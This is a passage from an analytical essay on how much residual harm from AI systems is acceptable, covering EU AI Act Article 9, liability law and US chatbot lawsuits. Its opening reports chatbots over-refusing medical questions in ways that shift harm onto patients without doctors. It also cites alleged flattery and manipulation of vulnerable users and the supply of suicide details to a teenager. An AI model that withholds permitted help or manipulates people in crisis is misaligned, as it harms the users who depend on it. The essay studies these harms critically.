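The size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 graded these answers, including its own. Its grades showed a large gap between its answers to patients and its answers to doctors, while a Google model's grades showed almost none. Gringras also wrote the cases to bring safety and helpfulness into conflict, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

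Developers accept the criticism in principle. Gringras notes that Anthropic's published position puts helpfulness first when withholding information would cause harm, and that OpenAI has made similar statements. Safe completion is OpenAI's practical answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change that keeps the same refusals but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. However, an alternative helps the patient with ten days of pills only if she can get it, and she has already tried following the advice to see a psychiatrist.

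Refusals of this kind shift harm towards people with the least access to other help. A patient with a good doctor loses little when a chatbot declines to answer, while one without a doctor may guess or turn to a less careful chatbot. Other safeguards can shift harm too. If the navigation app stops sending drivers down the icy lane on winter nights, they are safer, but a village on the main road gets the extra traffic.

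## How much remaining harm is acceptable, and who answers for it?

Read literally, the 2019 principle forbids all harm, but no safeguard prevents all of it. For a chatbot with a billion conversations a week, one serious harm per million conversations means 1,000 cases a week, or 52,000 a year. Making the chatbot a thousand times safer would still leave 52 cases a year.

At the original rate of one in a million per conversation, someone who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of serious harm each year. Many people would accept that for a service they find useful. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly among users. If half of the harm falls on the 1% of users who are in a crisis, their chance is about 1 in 40 a year.

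European law allows providers to sell systems with some residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. It also makes them pay for some of the resulting harm, even if nobody intended it.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as software that recommends whether a public office should grant or refuse a benefits claim, with a caseworker making the final decision. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use.

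Under Article 9(2), the provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It might find that the software tends to refuse people with irregular incomes. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers with a long queue confirming every refusal without reading it. After the sale, it must evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals. For example, if carers win their appeals unusually often, the software may be assessing their claims wrongly.

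A provider would have a weak case for assessing the unread refusals but doing nothing about them. In the text on the AI Act Explorer, the measures it must adopt next have to address the risks identified under point (a), which seems to leave out misuse because it mentions only intended use. But Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65* also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse, which it describes as resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". It adds that providers should not have to give a system extra training to deal with misuse, though it encourages them to consider it.

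Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of the benefits software cannot hire more caseworkers, but it can require a written reason before anyone confirms a refusal. Whether the risk falls under Article 9 may therefore depend on how someone describes it. A provider that wants a narrow duty will call it a staffing problem, while a regulator will look for where the software could have slowed the caseworker down.

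Read literally, Article 9(3) also has the odd result that the article, including its test of acceptability, would not apply to a risk that no design or information could reduce. A court could avoid this by pointing out that a provider can nearly always reduce a risk by narrowing the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. The second condition matters because small risks add up. If a system has 40 separate hazards and each harms one person in 100,000, the system harms about one person in 2,500. The article does not say who decides what is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and a regulator may disagree later.

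Two other paragraphs make this harder to manipulate. The provider must choose its metrics and probability thresholds before testing, so it cannot set the pass mark to fit the results. It must also consider whether the system is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

### The dispute over "reasonably foreseeable" and "acceptable"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered all "known and foreseeable" risks. Lawmakers later changed "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", and legal scholars disagree about how hard a provider must look for risks.

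Some writers borrow an economic test from negligence law, under which a provider should keep searching for hazards while the expected benefit of another search exceeds its cost. Suppose a study costs €200,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a hazard that would otherwise cause €50 million of harm. The expected benefit is €500,000, so the provider should do the study. If the hazard would cause only €5 million of harm, the expected benefit is €50,000 and the provider may skip it.

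Others prefer a rule of thumb that the effort to find risks should grow with the possible harm, so that a provider could almost never claim a catastrophe was unforeseeable. They would also treat a risk as known if the provider could have found it with reasonable effort, for instance in a public incident database. The two approaches often agree, since a larger harm also raises the expected benefit of looking. They differ when nobody can estimate the chance of finding anything, because the economic test needs that estimate to calculate the expected benefit.

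How much remaining risk is "acceptable" is harder to settle. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and the final text changed this to "as far as technically feasible". Technical feasibility is different from affordability, and the final text left out an explicit reasonableness test that the European Parliament had proposed for this provision. Both points weigh against some scholars' conclusion that providers may now stop when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents.

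Scholars also disagree about whether a system's benefits can excuse its risks. EU medical device law explicitly requires risks to be weighed against benefits to patients. Article 9 of the AI Act does not, which suggests that a provider cannot offset harm to some people with benefits to others. But the Act also lists support for innovation among its aims, and a rule that ignored benefits would treat software that finds tumours the same as software that calculates bonuses. Courts cannot settle this question under Article 9 until its duties apply.

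Courts usually examine a decision only after someone has been hurt, when people tend to overestimate how predictable the harm was. One proposed remedy comes from company law, where courts in many countries do not second-guess a business decision if the managers were well informed and acted in good faith. Regulators would likewise focus more on how a provider reached its decision than on how it turned out. This would protect careful providers from unfair blame. However, the company-law rule mainly protects managers from shareholders, who chose to invest and share the profits. People whom the software wrongly refuses benefits made no such choice and get no share of the profits, so the case for leniency is weaker.

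### A standard without a number

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry with a sample of the draft. The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists the standard's publication date as 30 March 2027.

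The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and the provider has to work out what those values are. A note describes consultation as useful for including different views, and the draft also mentions charities and other representatives who can speak for affected groups. Still, it seems that two providers of similar benefits software could set different limits, such as one wrongful refusal in 100 and one in 1,000, and both follow the standard if each had evidence for its choice.

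The draft is more definite about harm. It counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person loses nothing and never finds out, as with secret surveillance. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. A provider could sensibly set a tolerable rate of interference only for qualified rights. Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only when it can affect people's health or rights, so the draft is narrower than the 2019 principle, which asks for consideration of the natural environment in itself.

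VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a provider may not put a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable. VDE, a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, adds that the provider must describe acceptable residual risks in the instructions for use. The benefits office would then learn about the risk of wrongful refusals, but the people claiming benefits would probably never see the instructions.

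### When the duties apply, and what they leave out

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date given on the AI Act Explorer's page on Article 9. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

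Separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

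A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four such risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here too the provider sets the limit, because companies that sign the code must define in advance which levels of risk they consider acceptable.

An ordinary chatbot that flatters a person in crisis could fall outside both sets of rules. It does not become a high-risk system just because someone in distress uses it. The code's category of harmful manipulation concerns the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, so it is a poor fit for a harmful conversation with one person. The 52,000 cases a year in the opening example could therefore be mostly a matter for liability law.

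### Four ways to judge acceptability

People deciding whether a risk is acceptable mostly use some version of four tests. The pharmacy's medicine chatbot shows how they differ. Suppose it has 100 million conversations a year and 300 of them end in serious harm. Without it, the same people would search the web or ask relatives, and 500 would come to serious harm. The pharmacy could pay pharmacists €30 million a year to check the riskiest answers, which would prevent 100 of the 300 harms at €300,000 each. Suppose also that society values preventing one such harm at €200,000.

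| Test | Question | May the pharmacy do without the pharmacists? |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would the extra safeguard cost grossly more than the harm it prevents? | Probably not, since €300,000 is only half as much again as €200,000 |
| Comparison | Does the chatbot harm fewer people than what it replaces? | Yes, 300 against 500 |
| Benefit against harm | Are the total benefits greater than the total harm? | Yes, if each conversation is worth more than 60 cents on average |
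| Precaution | Could it do grave or irreversible harm that the figures miss? | Only if someone has good reason to rule this out |

The test that risk must be **as low as reasonably practicable** comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The best argument for the test is that it favours the people at risk, who did not choose the design and may get none of the profit. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would let the pharmacy save €30 million even though 100 more people would be harmed.

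Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also uses outer limits. It treats a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the serious harms in the opening example were deaths, the person with ten conversations a week would face a risk more than five times the upper limit.

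The test is weak because the company usually supplies the estimates. It knows what a safeguard would cost, and it gains if the regulator believes a high figure. There is also no agreed number at which a cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate.

One way to judge an AI system's remaining harm is to compare it with the harm a person or an existing system would cause instead. Banning a chatbot that harms 300 people would be hard to justify if 500 would be harmed without it. Lawmakers have used this argument for driverless cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving is justifiable only if it is expected to reduce harm overall compared with human driving.

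A system can cause less total harm than the alternative and still harm some people more. Suppose that on certain roads human drivers injure 90 people in cars and 10 on foot each year, while automated cars would injure 35 in cars and 25 on foot. Injuries fall by 40%, but two and a half times as many pedestrians are hurt, and the benefit goes mostly to people who ride in cars. A test that only requires a system to do less harm than the alternative also gives the provider no reason to improve the system once it passes. Almost any chatbot would pass where the alternative is very bad, as it is for a patient with no doctor.

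Doctors prescribe chemotherapy even though it harms nearly everyone who takes it, because the same patients stand to benefit. A test that counted only harm would rule the treatment out, so deciding whether a harm is acceptable has to count benefits too.

Testing whether total benefits exceed total harm becomes a problem when the benefits and the harm go to different people. Suppose a chatbot saves a million users 32 minutes each and causes the death of one person who would have lived another 60 years. The time saved comes to about 61 years, so the chatbot passes. Few people would think those half-hours make up for a death. The result also becomes more favorable as a product gains users, even though the person who dies loses just as much. The test is most convincing when the same people receive the benefits, run the risk and know about both.

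**Precaution.** The other tests need estimates, which sometimes don't exist. For example, researchers would need years to measure how years of daily conversations with a chatbot affect a child's development. If the harm could be serious and hard to reverse, waiting for proof means that the evidence will come from the first generation of users. A precautionary approach would restrict such use until there is good reason to think it is safe. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, said in late 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with them, according to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

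The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary rule forbids every option, because every option has risks, including doing nothing. A lonely teenager who loses access to a chatbot might talk to a friend or to nobody. People who would have benefited from a restricted product are hard to identify, so they seldom complain, whereas people harmed by a permitted one can be identified and can sue.

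Each test suits a different decision. Comparison is a sensible minimum, because a system that does more harm than what it replaces needs a very strong justification. The British test is better for deciding whether to add another safeguard. Precaution is most useful for harm that is irreversible and hard to measure, but it should come with a plan to gather the missing evidence, because otherwise a temporary restriction could become permanent.

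### Paying for harm that nobody intended

A regulator's approval does not help someone who has already been hurt. Under most negligence law, an injured person has to show that somebody was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. Under product liability, the claimant must still show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove fault.

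The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after release.

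Suppose the driver with the broken wrist sues the company behind the navigation app. He would argue that people are entitled to expect a navigation app not to send them down a dangerous lane in winter. He would not need to show that anyone at the company was careless or had thought of ice. The company could not rely on a clause in its terms that excludes liability, because the directive makes such clauses ineffective. It could try to show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Most EU countries accept this defence, but it would probably be hard to make here because the danger of ice is well known. The company might do better by arguing that the driver could see the ice and was driving too fast, which could reduce or remove his compensation.

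The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a provider that ignores Article 9 could find it harder to defend itself. Complying with Article 9 doesn't give a provider immunity. The law may let a company sell a system with an acceptable residual risk and still make it compensate the people the system harms, which seems fair, since the company profits from the sales that create the risk.

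When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If a faulty model inside another company's app causes an injury, neither the model's developer nor the app's maker can refuse to pay the victim because the other is also liable. They have to divide the cost between themselves. A deployer that only uses the system, such as the benefits office, is usually liable under other laws, including those on negligence and discrimination.

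The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy by themselves. The patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over could claim only if they showed that this had damaged their health. The villagers with heavy traffic outside their homes would probably get nothing.

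Liability also creates a weaker incentive than it may seem. Even if the pharmacy has to pay €200,000 for every serious harm, it saves money by not hiring the pharmacists, who cost €300,000 for each harm they prevent. If only one victim in four makes a successful claim, the average payment falls to €50,000 per harm, and a company that cares only about money would reject a safeguard that cost €60,000 per harm prevented. Many victims never learn that software was involved, so liability cannot replace rules that apply before release.

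### The American chatbot cases

Families in the United States have sued chatbot makers under product liability law, which varies by state. In California, a court can find a design defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits in light of feasible alternatives. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury then considers some of the same questions as in the acceptability tests, but after the harm has occurred.

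Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Duffy reports that Garcia alleged the company lacked proper safety measures, her son had become deeply attached to its chatbots, and the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death.

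The case did not go to trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", which still had to be finalised and approved, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI* reports that the terms were not disclosed. The defendants settled four other cases at about the same time. The settlements may compensate the families, but they leave no finding about the design that other courts or developers could use.

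In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son detailed information about suicide, and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the company's claim that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and said Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act. No trial had tested either account when Thubron wrote the article.

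The defence combines an argument about foreseeability with one about causation. The terms of service do not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a rule against a certain use suggests that the company expected some people to try it. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users with possible signs of suicide or self-harm came six months after Adam Raine's death, so they do not prove what the company knew earlier, but they make it hard to argue that later cases were unforeseeable. The causation argument is stronger in principle. A court has to decide what would probably have happened with a safer design, and evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to that, although a person already at risk may also be the one a safer design would have protected.

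In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents the claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In the other two suits, adults allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis.

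OpenAI disputes that product liability applies to ChatGPT. In three suits in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court in November to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The ruling in Garcia's case does not bind other federal judges, even in Florida.

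These suits also differ from Garcia's in that the gunman intended the harm, so the claimants have to explain why the maker of a tool he used should answer for it. A court could accept that a chatbot is a product and still reject their claims, for example if the chatbot gave him only facts he could have found in a library.

The European directive treats software as a product, but its introductory recitals say that information is not one, which leaves part of the argument about products unsettled. A company might argue that a wrong dose from a medicine chatbot is information, like a misprint in a book. The injured person would reply that the defect is in the software, which should have asked about her kidneys before it answered. Her argument seems better, because the chatbot composed its answer for her, whereas a book is the same for every reader.

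On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The suits rely on consumer protection law, which is mainly about whether a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, so the states may not need to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. However, any penalties would usually go to the state, not to the families.

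Winning a lawsuit is also worth little if the company cannot pay. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Character.AI was bankrupt. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them. Garcia had also sued Google, which has far more money. But someone harmed by a small company with no rich partner and no insurance could win in court and still bear most of the cost.
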